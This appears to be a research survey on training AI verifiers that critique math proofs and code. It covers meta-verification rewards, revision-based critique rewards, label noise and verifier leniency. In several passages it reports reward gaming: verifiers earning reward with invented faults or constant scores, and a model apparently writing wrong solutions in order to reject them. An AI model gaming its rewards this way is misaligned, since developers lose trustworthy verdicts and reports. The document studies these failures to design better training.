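Even with perfect labels, a verifier can earn full reward by giving the right verdict and inventing the fault. Wu and Raghunathan give an example in which the problem is to count the triples of whole numbers from 1 to 5 that make $(a+b)(a+c)(b+c)$ not divisible by 4. The correct answer is 48, but the solution gives 54. Qwen3-8B, before any training as a verifier, correctly judged the solution wrong. But in its critique it blamed the final count, recalculated it as $3\times 2\times 3\times 3=54$, and ended by agreeing with the solution. Their trained verifier also rejected the solution, partly for overlooking cases where two of the sums are even "but not both divisible by 2", which is a contradiction.

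Even strong models often reject flawed proofs for inadequate reasons. In the proof-checking test of *AdvancedMathBench*, eleven models rejected an average of 57.5% of flawed proofs. The average fell by 12.3 points when the reasons also had to agree with an expert's analysis, so about one in five correct rejections had inadequate reasons. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the share was one in four.

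### Rating the critiques

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, from November 2025, describes a way to reward the reasons directly. The DeepSeek team collected 17,503 olympiad-style proof problems and had a model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

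The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and then give its own score. If $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's, the reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|.$$

A verifier that always answers 0.5 never earns less than 0.5, and the faults it lists make no difference.

The team therefore asked experts to rate the verifier's critiques as well, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings. Its rating then became a factor in the verifier's reward:

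$$R = R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because its argument is circular. A critique that also gives the proof 0, but because of a nonexistent algebra error, used to score 1 and now scores 0. A critique that reports both the circular argument and the nonexistent error scores 0.5.

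Those figures follow from the rating rules, which concern only the faults a critique names. The rating is 0 if all of those faults are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, the rating is 1, or 0.5 when the critique misdescribes the proof or gives a score that doesn't fit its own findings. A critique that names no faults counts as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors.

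Meta-verification in this form catches invented faults but not missed ones. A missed fault affects the score reward only if it changes the verifier's score. If a proof has two fatal errors, the verifier needs to find only one, and it risks half the reward by adding a doubtful complaint. The rating doesn't cover praise either, so a verifier can still earn the full reward by approving a correct proof without reading it. Rahman and colleagues do ask about missed errors in the prompt for their critique-and-merge method, but the checking model then has to find those errors itself.

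On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. These ratings came from the meta-verifier, the same model whose ratings the verifier was trained to maximise. Part of the rise may therefore come from critiques that suit the meta-verifier. New ratings from experts would be better evidence of whether the critiques improved.

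The team applied the same idea to the model that writes the proofs, which must assess each proof after writing it. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on the accuracy of the model's own score for the proof, multiplied by the rating of its self-critique. A failed proof gets a reward of 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults, and zero if the model declares it correct.

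### Labelling new proofs by repeated checks

As the proof writer improved, its remaining errors became harder for experts to find. The team began showing experts several model-written critiques of each proof, and noticed that it is easier to check a named fault than to find one. This let them automate the labelling:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent critiques of a proof.
2. For every critique that reports a fault, the model writes $m$ checks of whether the fault is real. The critique counts as confirmed if most of its checks agree with it.
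3. If at least $k$ of the critiques that gave the lowest score are confirmed, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no critique has a confirmed fault, the label is 1.
5. In every other case, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Here are four invented proofs with $n=4$, $m=3$ and $k=2$:

| Proof | Scores from the four critiques | Critiques that at least two of three checks confirm | Outcome |
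|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | Both that gave 0 | Label 0 |
| B | 0, 0.5, 1, 1 | None | Label 1 |
| C | 0, 1, 1, 1 | The one that gave 0 | Discard or ask an expert |
| D | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | Both that gave 0.5 | Discard or ask an expert |

Proof C has a confirmed fault that appears in only one critique. Proof D has two confirmed critiques that both give it 0.5, but the rule uses only the lowest score, and the critique that gave 0 failed its checks.

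The checks matter because a large number of critiques will nearly always include some false alarms. Suppose the verifier writes 32 critiques of each correct proof, and 10% of them invent a fault, always giving the same score. With $k=2$ and no checks, 84% of correct proofs would get a false label. Now suppose each check wrongly confirms an invented fault 20% of the time. A majority of three checks would wrongly confirm one about 10% of the time, and 4% of correct proofs would get a false label. Another 24% would go to experts or be lost.

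Writing many critiques helps with flaws that the verifier finds only occasionally. If each critique has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, at least two of the 32 will find it more than 99% of the time. If the chance is 1%, all 32 will miss it 72% of the time, and the proof will get the label 1. These figures assume that the critiques and checks are independent. They may not be, since every check may accept the same persuasive invented fault, and every critique may miss a real flaw of an unfamiliar kind.

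In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. The team's quality checks found that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, though *DeepSeekMath-V2* gives no rate of agreement. With a large amount of computation, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, according to expert graders. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the model's own verification attempts. These results are indirect evidence that the verification works well on such problems, but they don't show how much meta-verification contributed.

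### Judging a critique by the revision it produces

A developer without expert ratings can judge a critique by giving it to a solver and checking whether the revised solution is correct. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for computer programs in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, running tests to check whether each revision worked. In their method, CTRL, they used the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder as the starting point for both the critic and the solver, and trained only the critic.

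The critic first learned to imitate critiques that the model had written with the help of a hint based on the test results. For a program that failed some tests, the hint was an input with the expected and actual outputs. For a program that failed every test, the hint was to ask for a fresh start. The researchers dropped critiques that mentioned the hint and trained the critic without showing it the hint. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise.

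These are the results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, after one revision. The middle columns are shares of all problems, and the last is the average of the ordinary F1 scores for recognising passing and failing programs:

| Critic | Problems solved | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88% | | | |
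| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 61.19 |
| After imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 68.55 |
| After the revision reward | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 69.10 |

Imitation training improved the verdicts by seven points but did not change the number of problems solved. Training with the revision reward then barely changed the verdicts but raised the success rate by 3.4 points. Much of that gain came from the solver breaking fewer programs that were already correct. The imitation-trained critic had led it to break more than a third of them.

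The finished critic also raised the success rate of GPT-4o, a stronger solver than the one it trained with, from 20.61% to 23.03% after one revision and 25.45% after five.

### When a bad critique leads to a good revision

A critique with false reasons can still receive the revision reward. Xie, Chen and colleagues print a critique of a program that should count the substrings of a binary string with at most $k$ zeros or at most $k$ ones. The program adds the number of substrings that meet the first condition to the number that meet the second, so it double-counts any substring that meets both. For the string "10" and $k=1$, it returns 6 instead of 3.

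The critique vaguely mentions overlap, but it also falsely claims that the program considers only runs of identical digits. It recommends testing every substring in turn. A program written that way would count each substring once, so the advice would fix the fault even if the solver believed the false explanation.

A capable solver may not need advice. If it solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, a critique that rejects a wrong solution for a false reason will still lead to a correct revision about 40% of the time, provided the reason doesn't mislead the solver. A critique can also succeed by revealing the answer, which is why the CTRL prompt forbids direct solutions. But a sound critique gets no credit if the solver is too weak to act on it.

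CTRL's critic seems to have learned to recommend rewriting. The average similarity between the old and new programs was 0.313, where 1 means identical code, compared with 0.482 for the untrained critic. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, more programs were correct after revision with its critiques, but 16.61% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.54% of first attempts.

Chance adds further noise. Suppose a sound critique leads to a right revision 60% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time. If the solver writes one revision for each, the sound critique scores higher in 36% of comparisons and lower in 16%, and the rest are ties. With eight revisions each, it scores higher in 72% and lower in 14%. Extra revisions reduce this noise but don't help when both critiques are equally useful and only one is true.

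*CIVER* (2026), on code review, tests the reason more directly by changing the program. If a complaint is valid, fixing the fault it names should weaken the complaint, and unrelated edits should not affect it. The same test would work for some mathematical critiques. In the problem about Carol's song, replacing 90 minutes with 1.5 hours in step 3 resolves the complaint about mixed units. The complaint about step 2 is false because that step already uses 1.5 hours, so there is nothing to fix.

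### Combining verdict and revision rewards

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, also found that a model can judge mathematics solutions accurately while writing critiques that help little. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model, filtered by verdict. Its accuracy at judging solutions to the 2025 AIME rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but its critiques raised the solver's success rate only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critiques often located the error but then gave vague advice or restated the problem.

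They went on to reinforcement learning, first with a reward for the verdict and then with an added reward equal to the share of eight revisions that were right. The critic gets this second reward only when it correctly rejects a wrong solution. Otherwise it could profit from rejecting correct solutions that the solver would simply repeat. To measure what the addition was worth, they gave another version the same amount of training on the verdict reward alone. The solver's success rates after revision were:

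| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered critiques | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then the verdict reward only | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Then the verdict reward, with the revision reward added later | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points, and the verdict reward accounted for most of the improvement, partly because the solver revises only rejected solutions, so better verdicts help even if the critiques stay the same. With a stronger starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the revision reward raised the 2025 AIME result by 1.2 points and slightly lowered the other two.

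Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, trained one model to solve problems and to critique its own solutions. By a second-order rollout they mean a critique sampled for one of those solutions, which is unrelated to the rollouts that complete partial solutions. They worried about the lucky guesses that a verdict reward pays for, so they added a payment based on a single revision. A right verdict earns 0.7. A right revision earns another 0.7 if the critique rejected the solution, and 0.1 if it approved. The total rewards are:

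| Original solution | Verdict | Revision is right | Revision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Reject | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | Approve | 0.1 | 0 |
| Correct | Approve | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Correct | Reject | 0.7 | 0 |

With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the extra reward improved both verdict accuracy and problem solving. This is encouraging for a measure that needs so few resources, though neither result shows that the reasons became sounder. The last two rows show a weakness: if the solver keeps its right answer, falsely rejecting a correct solution reduces the reward by only 0.1 compared with approving it. The condition that Tang and colleagues put on their revision reward avoids this problem.

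Balancing the labels also improved accuracy. Only about 10% of the model's solutions were right early in training, and about 45% later, so the verdict reward favoured rejection throughout. The researchers kept one right and one wrong solution per problem and dropped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. Compared with drawing solutions at random, this raised verdict accuracy from 74.9% to 78.6% and problem-solving accuracy from 57.3% to 59.3%. Keeping the random solutions but giving the rarer class a larger reward raised verdict accuracy to 77.4%.

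Balance alone may not protect a model that supplies its own solutions. When training rewarded only the critiques, the model apparently took the shortcut of writing wrong solutions and rejecting them all. A fixed set of solutions worked better in that case. When the model was also rewarded for solving problems, fresh solutions worked better than fixed ones.

Other projects combine the two signals differently. *Critique-RL* (2025) also trains the verdict first. It then rewards critiques that lead to correct revisions, with an extra term that keeps the verdicts accurate so the critic doesn't become too cautious or too aggressive. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards critiques based on preferences among the revised responses, so nobody has to rate the critiques directly.

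### Whether rating critiques helps

The evidence on meta-verification conflicts. *AdvancedMathBench* supports it, since its verifier caught more flawed proofs when the reward also covered the reasons. But its rater, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had an easier task than DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which learned from expert ratings but has no expert analysis to consult when it rates a new critique. With an expert's analysis to compare against, gpt-oss-120b agreed with human raters 96.7% of the time. When it judged proofs without that analysis, it rejected only 38.7% of the flawed ones.

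In one version of Wu and Raghunathan's experiment on hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 rated Qwen3-8B's critiques, and its ratings formed part of the reward. They used GPT-5.2 because they didn't have DeepSeek's meta-verifier. This version had little effect on how many problems the solver got right after revision. Their own method, which uses a teacher that sees a reference solution, helped much more.

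One possible explanation is the use of GPT-5.2 as a substitute rater. It hadn't trained on expert ratings of critiques, and Wu and Raghunathan don't report how well its ratings matched human ones. On *AdvancedMathBench*, it rejected 65.0% of flawed proofs but gave adequate reasons for rejecting only 50.8%. A rater that can't tell whether a fault is real may reward critiques that confidently describe invented faults.

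The verifier may also have been too weak to benefit from any rater. A rating can only favour some of the critiques that the verifier already writes. If one critique in 50 finds the real fault, a group of eight contains no such critique 85% of the time, and even a perfect rater can't help. The teacher's word-by-word guidance doesn't depend on the group containing a good critique, which should matter most on problems as hard as these.

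The two projects also measured different things. DeepSeek's ratings measure whether the named faults exist, while Wu and Raghunathan counted successful revisions. A true critique can still be unhelpful, for example if it says that a limit is wrong without explaining why. Training could therefore remove many invented faults without changing the solver's success rate.

The experiment is good evidence that using a strong general model as a rater, without further training, may not make a small verifier's critiques useful on problems too hard for it. It is weak evidence against using a rater trained on expert judgments, or against using ratings to make critiques more truthful. To test whether ratings make critiques more truthful, experts would have to rate critiques from two verifiers trained on the same labels, only one of which had the rating in its reward, without knowing which verifier wrote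 each critique. Giving the solver both sets of critiques with the true verdicts attached would then show whether the more truthful critiques are also more useful.

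## What each source teaches the verifier to accept

Even when a reward covers the reasons, which verdict counts as right still depends on a label. Every source includes some wrong labels. Which of these errors a verifier learns depends on how they are distributed as well as how many there are.

### From label errors to verdicts

Suppose that a piece of work, judged by everything the verifier can see in it, is correct with probability $p$. Let $r$ be the share of correct work that gets the label "incorrect", and $a$ the share of flawed work that gets the label "correct". Then

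$$\Pr(\text{label is ``correct''})=(1-r)\,p+a\,(1-p).$$

A verifier that fits its labels learns this probability instead of $p$. For a kind of flawed work that it can recognise, $p=0$ and this probability equals $a$, so the verifier accepts that kind of work once $a$ passes one half. It likewise rejects a recognisable kind of correct work once $r$ passes one half.

When the verifier is unsure, it accepts if

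$$p>\frac{\tfrac12-a}{1-r-a},$$

provided that $r+a<1$. If both error rates are 20%, this threshold is still 0.5. If $a=0.4$ and $r=0$, it drops to 0.17, so the verifier accepts work that is nearly five times as likely to be flawed as correct.

Suppose the labels wrongly approve 20% of flawed work. If these mistakes are spread evenly across kinds of flaw, $a=0.2$ for each kind, and a verifier with enough data rejects all flawed work, making it more accurate than its labels. If the labels instead always approve one kind of flaw that makes up a fifth of flawed work, and never approve the rest, the average is still 20%, but the verifier learns to accept that kind.

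Some of the cases from earlier sections give these values:

| Flawed work | Source of the label | $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind, with label errors spread evenly | Any | 0.20 |
| A wrong step that the completion model repairs in 10% of attempts | Eight rollouts, where any success counts | 0.57 |
| A flaw that each annotator misses 60% of the time | ProcessBench's voting rule | 0.68 |
| Flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer | The final answer | 1 |

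The threshold of one half also applies to reinforcement learning on verdicts. Let $a$ be the fraction of a given kind of flawed work that is labeled correct. If the reward is 1 for matching the label and −1 otherwise, approving that work gives an average reward of $2a-1$ and rejecting it gives $1-2a$, so approval is rewarded more when $a$ is above one half.

Training on filtered critiques changes the threshold. Let the critic reject a kind of flawed work in a share $d$ of its critiques, independently of the label. The filter keeps approvals in a share $a(1-d)$ of cases and rejections in a share $(1-a)d$. Approvals outnumber rejections when

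$$a(1-d)>(1-a)d,\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad a>d.$$

Even a low rate of label errors is harmful for flaws that the critic usually misses. With $a=0.2$ and $d=0.1$, the filter keeps 18 approvals and 8 rejections from every 100 critiques, so the verifier learns to accept. With a better critic, the verifier can learn to reject even when many labels are wrong. For example, with $a=0.57$ and $d=0.8$, the filter keeps about 11 approvals and 34 rejections. This may be another reason why the choice of labelling rule mattered so little for GenPRM, which had a strong critic. When $a=1$, the filter keeps only approvals, however good the critic is.

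### Why voting over critiques does not help

If a verifier approves a flawed step in 57% of its critiques, a majority vote over 33 critiques approves it about 79% of the time, and a vote over 101 critiques about 92%. Voting makes the verifier return its usual verdict more consistently, whether or not that verdict is right.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this pattern. With one critique per solution, Qwen3-8B found the first error in 58% to 67% of flawed solutions on the four parts of ProcessBench. Voting among four critiques raised all four figures by 3 to 5 points. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B found the first error in only 10% to 22% of flawed solutions, and voting raised two of its figures slightly and lowered the other two.

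They also tested FARE-20B, a trained critique-writing verifier from *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, on Hard2Verify, a human-annotated test built from recent olympiad and Putnam problems. With one critique per solution, it found the first error in 28.5% of flawed solutions and passed 76.2% of correct ones. With a vote among eight critiques, the figures were 28.3% and 87.3%. The vote may pass more correct solutions partly because all approvals count as the same answer, while rejections can split between different steps.

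Another of their experiments suggests why sampling more critiques adds so little. Just before the verifier writes its paragraph on a step, its internal state already indicates whether it will accept that step. Shifting that state towards rejection cut Qwen3-8B's wrongful acceptances on the MATH part of ProcessBench by as much as a third. In one case, the original critique repeated a solution's arithmetic error, but the altered model worked out that $(x-16+100)-25$ is $x+59$, not $x+44$. A critique may therefore be partly a justification for a verdict the model already leaned towards.

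### Two assumptions behind the rule

The rule assumes that the verifier has enough data to learn the label error rate for each kind of work. This seems reasonable for common kinds. Li and colleagues found that adding randomly chosen rollout-labelled data soon stopped improving their score-only verifiers for problems with images. Training four times over on a random quarter of the data, to match the computation of a full run, gave only moderately worse results. Based on a theoretical analysis, they attribute the plateau to noise in the labels rather than a shortage of examples.

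The Qwen team's results also support this. A verifier trained on rollout labels for 860,000 solutions had an average F1 of 40.1 on ProcessBench, and one trained on at least three million had 40.2. Rare flaws are an exception, because the verifier may see too few examples to learn how the labels treat them. It will then judge each one like the work it most resembles.

The second assumption, that the verifier learns only from its labels, fails in practice because the verifier starts from a model that can already do a good deal of mathematics. The score-only verifier in *FreePRM* (2025) was trained without any step labels, yet it beat one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels by 24.1 points on ProcessBench, so it must have learned to judge steps from something else. It still scored below a verifier trained on human labels.

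Prior knowledge may matter most early in training. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve problems when half of the answer keys were wrong. At first, its accuracy against the true answers rose about equally on problems with correct and wrong keys. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong keys fell behind. If verifiers behave similarly, the rule describes the result of long training, and developers may avoid some of the damage by stopping earlier.

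### Rollout, model-judged and human labels compared

The most direct comparison of label sources is the one that Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team made with score-only verifiers, all built from one 7-billion-parameter model. The human labels covered about 264,000 examples, less than a third of the number with labels from rollouts or a model judge. In each pair below, the first figure is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier found the first error, and the second is the share of correct solutions it passed:

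| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 62.3% / 91.2% | 35.2% / 71.9% | 12.7% / 41.3% | 12.1% / 54.4% |
| Model judge | 44.0% / 99.0% | 33.5% / 94.8% | 24.7% / 97.1% | 22.3% / 95.4% |
| People | 53.1% / 95.3% | 48.0% / 90.1% | 35.7% / 87.3% | 29.8% / 86.3% |

On OlympiadBench, the verifier trained on rollout labels finds the first error in only 12.7% of flawed solutions. It also rejects most correct solutions, so it probably rejects most flawed ones too but often blames the wrong step. "Unreliable on hard problems" therefore describes this verifier more accurately than "lenient".

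The verifier trained on the judge's labels is lenient. It passes at least 94% of correct solutions on every part, so most of the errors it misses are probably in solutions it accepts. A judge that overlooks a kind of flaw produces a high $a$ and a low $r$ for that kind.

The verifier trained on human labels has the best balance except on GSM8K, where the one trained on rollouts does better. This is slightly surprising, because a completion model should easily recover from mistakes in grade-school problems. Perhaps the model tends to build on a wrong number already in the solution without checking it.

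Rollout labels don't always make a verifier strict. Trained on Math-Shepherd's public labels, the same starting model accepted 93.8% of correct OlympiadBench solutions and found the first error in only 7.4% of flawed ones. Math-Shepherd covers only GSM8K and MATH problems, where correct steps should be less likely to be followed by eight failed rollouts. The difficulty of the training problems may affect how strict the verifier is as much as the labelling method does.

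### Why Best-of-N reverses the order

The Qwen team also had each verifier choose among eight solutions per problem on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Source of the labels | Right answers chosen, Best-of-8 | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Verifiers trained on rollout labels are the worst at finding errors but the best at choosing answers, because best-of-N counts only final answers and rollout labels train a verifier to predict them. Suppose three of the eight solutions reach the right answer, each through a flawed step, and one of the five wrong solutions contains an error too subtle for the verifier to detect. A verifier that detects the three flawed steps gives those solutions low scores and may choose the one with the subtle error, which counts as a failure. A verifier that predicts final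 answers chooses one of the three and gets full credit.

The reversal appears in these averages but is small. Minerva Math alone accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.0-point gap between rollouts and human labels, and human labels were slightly ahead on OlympiadBench. All three verifiers did worse than a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. Math-Shepherd's labels came last on both tests, with 64.3% and 28.9.

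A verifier can do well on both tests. In its larger run, the Qwen team trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on only the rollout labels that a judge agreed with. It scored 67.6% on Best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench.

### Right answers with flawed steps

Solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step show the largest differences between label sources. On the 521 solutions of this kind in ProcessBench, score-only verifiers built from the same 7-billion-parameter model found the flawed step this often:

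| Source of the labels | Average of the four parts | Omni-MATH alone |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's rollouts | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| People | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| Rollouts filtered by a judge | 53.9% | 56.0% |

The Omni-MATH column is more reliable than the average, because it is based on 259 solutions, while the average gives equal weight to GSM8K, which has only seven. The first row matches what the rule predicts, since rollouts nearly always approve such steps and $a$ is close to 1.

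Catching these solutions is only useful if the verifier doesn't also reject too many valid ones. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test called FlawedPositiveBench from the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer. It measures recall, the share of flawed solutions that a verifier catches, and precision, the share of its rejections that are justified. Many verifiers, including the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter one, had high recall but low precision. They often objected to trivial flaws such as an unsimplified fraction.

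Precision suffers partly because flawed solutions are in the minority. If a quarter of right-answer solutions are flawed, and a verifier catches 60% of those but also rejects 15% of the valid ones, its precision is

$$\frac{0.25\times0.60}{0.25\times0.60+0.75\times0.15}\approx 57\%.$$

The same project trained a critique-writing verifier for this task. The researchers collected solutions that reached the right answer from models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and used Qwen3-32B to label the first error in each solution or report that there was none. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these labels by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one, minus a penalty for naming the wrong step in a flawed solution. The penalty was $|\hat t-t|/n$, where $\hat t$ is the step the verifier named, $t$ is the labelled step and $n$ is the number of steps.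 For example, if an eight-step solution has its first error at step 3, naming step 3 earns 1, naming step 7 earns 0.5, and approving the solution earns −1.

The finished verifier outperformed Qwen3-32B, which supplied its labels, on both FlawedPositiveBench and ProcessBench. When the researchers used it to penalise flawed solutions while training a solver, the solver got more answers right and reached fewer of them through flawed reasoning.

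### The drift towards the last step

A verifier can also learn to judge mainly the final answer. The Qwen team checked which step score-only verifiers scored lowest. That score often determines how the whole solution ranks. For four open verifiers, the last step scored lowest in more than 40% of solutions, compared with the 12.5% expected if the lowest score fell equally often on each step of an eight-step solution. The share was much lower for the two verifiers that the Qwen team trained on filtered labels.

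The team attributes the low scores on last steps to developers tuning these verifiers for Best-of-N. Rollout labels probably contribute too. The last step leaves nothing to complete, so its label records only whether the final answer is right. That label is the least noisy in the solution and the easiest to learn. Some of the low scores are also correct, because a wrong answer often first appears on the last line.

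### Which findings hold for verifiers that write critiques

The Qwen team's verifiers wrote no critiques, so these comparisons are direct evidence only about labels, but experiments on critique-writing verifiers support several of their findings. DeepCritic did better with human labels than with rollout labels, though by a much smaller margin. ThinkPRM did better when its filter matched every step than when it matched only the final answer. Rahman and colleagues found that showing a teacher the known answer produced worse training critiques than a vote without it, which is consistent with a tendency to judge steps by the outcome.

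FAPO confirms that critique writers have trouble judging right answers with flawed steps, although in its tests they usually erred by objecting too much. The reversal under Best-of-N and the drift to the last step have not yet had a comparable test. A critique-writing verifier could plausibly drift differently, by working out the answer itself and approving any solution that reaches the same answer.

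### Whether verifiers lean towards accepting

General models prompted to verify solutions usually lean towards accepting them. On Hard2Verify, Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B passed 88.1% of correct solutions but found the first error in only 4.4% of flawed ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics reviewed another model's answers to grid puzzles and programming problems. In every pair of models, the critic endorsed wrong answers more often than it invented objections to right ones. The false acceptances came from checking too little, while the false rejections came from faulty reasoning during the check.

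Verifiers lean further toward accepting wrong answers when they resemble the solver. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 12 models as solvers and verifiers of each other's work. The more similar a pair's solutions were, the more readily the verifier accepted wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found the same bias on questions about medical images. After adjusting for each verifier's general leniency, all six accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models'. When a developer filters critiques, a critic from the solver's own family will therefore tend to have a lower $d$, so fewer label errors are enough to teach the verifier to accept a flaw.

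A verifier can still be too lenient after training, or it can become too strict. FARE-20B, fine-tuned from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, finds 28.5% of errors on Hard2Verify, up from 19.0% before fine-tuning. It also passes fewer correct solutions, 76.2% instead of 90.5%, so it is stricter but still misses most errors. Nemotron 3 Ultra became far too strict after training on its teacher's traces, though it was evaluated on a different test.

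Verifiers that don't write critiques can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check the work of AI agents. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid work (79.2% to 96.3% rejected) than at accepting valid work (21.1% to 70.2% accepted). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a score-only mathematics verifier that accepted 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

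Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. The label formula may explain this for trained verifiers. A judge that overlooks flaws gives a high $a$, and rollouts on hard problems give a high $r$, so the resulting verifiers tend to err in opposite directions.

### Noisy labels in reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about how much label noise reinforcement learning can tolerate. Nearly all their experiments train solvers with faulty rewards, but the same arithmetic applies. A correct output earns a reward with probability $1-r$, and a wrong one with probability $a$. The difference is

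$$J=1-r-a.$$

In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues derive what this means for training. Let $w$ be the probability of a wrong output, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In their model, $w$ changes at the rate

$$\dot w=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2.$$

Wrong outputs disappear during training if $J$ is positive, with noise affecting only how long this takes, but they displace correct outputs if $J$ is negative. In experiments with a small model on Python tasks, the direction also changed at $J=0$. If 20% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones are mislabeled, $J=0.6$ and training should succeed. For the two steps in the earlier rollout example, eight rollouts mislabel 57% of wrong steps and 66% of correct ones, so $J=-0.23$ and training on those labels would teach a verifier to prefer the wrong step.

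In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that training tolerated a fair amount of random noise. They randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of attempts at a programming problem. At noise rates up to 20%, the solver finished within one percentage point of a solver trained without noise, and at 30% within about two. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger. Reversing the results of individual attempts seemed to do more harm than reversing those of whole groups.

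Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier reports of good results from training on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong. They found that 16.4% of these keys were right or had to be removed as doubtful. A solver trained on the rest did 8 to 10 points worse than one trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for formatting its answer properly. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

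Much of the disagreement comes from testing different kinds of noise. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the solver met a problem, so the errors tended to cancel out. Zhu and Kang used fixed wrong answer keys taken from mistakes a model had made, so the solver earned reward for the same wrong answer every time.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors on arithmetic problems. Systematic false rejections and moderate random errors mostly slowed the solver's learning. Systematic false acceptances made it stop improving early or lose nearly all its ability. The initial error rate didn't predict which would happen. One pattern of errors led to collapse, while a similar pattern with a higher error rate only stopped further improvement.

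The experiments by Yang, Zhu and colleagues with wrong answer keys suggest that verifiers may be more vulnerable than solvers to label errors. A wrong key harms a solver only if it matches a mistake the solver sometimes makes. Otherwise, none of the solver's attempts are rewarded and it learns nothing from the problem. A verifier has only two possible verdicts, so it can nearly always produce the wrong one, and almost every label error can do harm. Requiring the verifier to name the first wrong step should help, because it will seldom name the same step as a mistaken label.

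### An audit

Most of these problems don't show up in a verifier's overall accuracy, but a developer can find them with a few hundred solutions and some careful reading.

**Measure the two error rates separately.** Sort solutions by the difficulty of the problem, using the share of attempts that the solver gets right, and by whether the final answer is right. Have people decide which solutions are valid. The results might look like this invented example:

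| Solutions | Accepted, easy problems | Accepted, hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, right answer | 96% | 65% |
| Flawed, wrong answer | 8% | 25% |
| Flawed, right answer | 45% | 80% |

If 80% of the flawed solutions to hard problems have wrong answers, the overall false acceptance rate there is 36%, a figure that doesn't show the 80% rate in the bottom row. With 100 solutions in each cell, a measured rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Zhu and Kang check their own filter on a sample of 100 and note that finding no errors in 100 cases puts the true rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

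The solutions should come from the solver that the verifier will judge. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers accept a larger share of correct solutions on easier problems, and catch a smaller share of wrong ones as the solver gets stronger. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the solver's own outputs at the start and end of training. If a language model must replace some of the human readers, it should come from a different model family than the one that supplied the labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that reusing the same family makes the test circular.

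Both the critiques that the filter kept and those it discarded are worth reading. Fifty from each of four groups is a reasonable start. The reader should decide whether each solution is valid before seeing its label.

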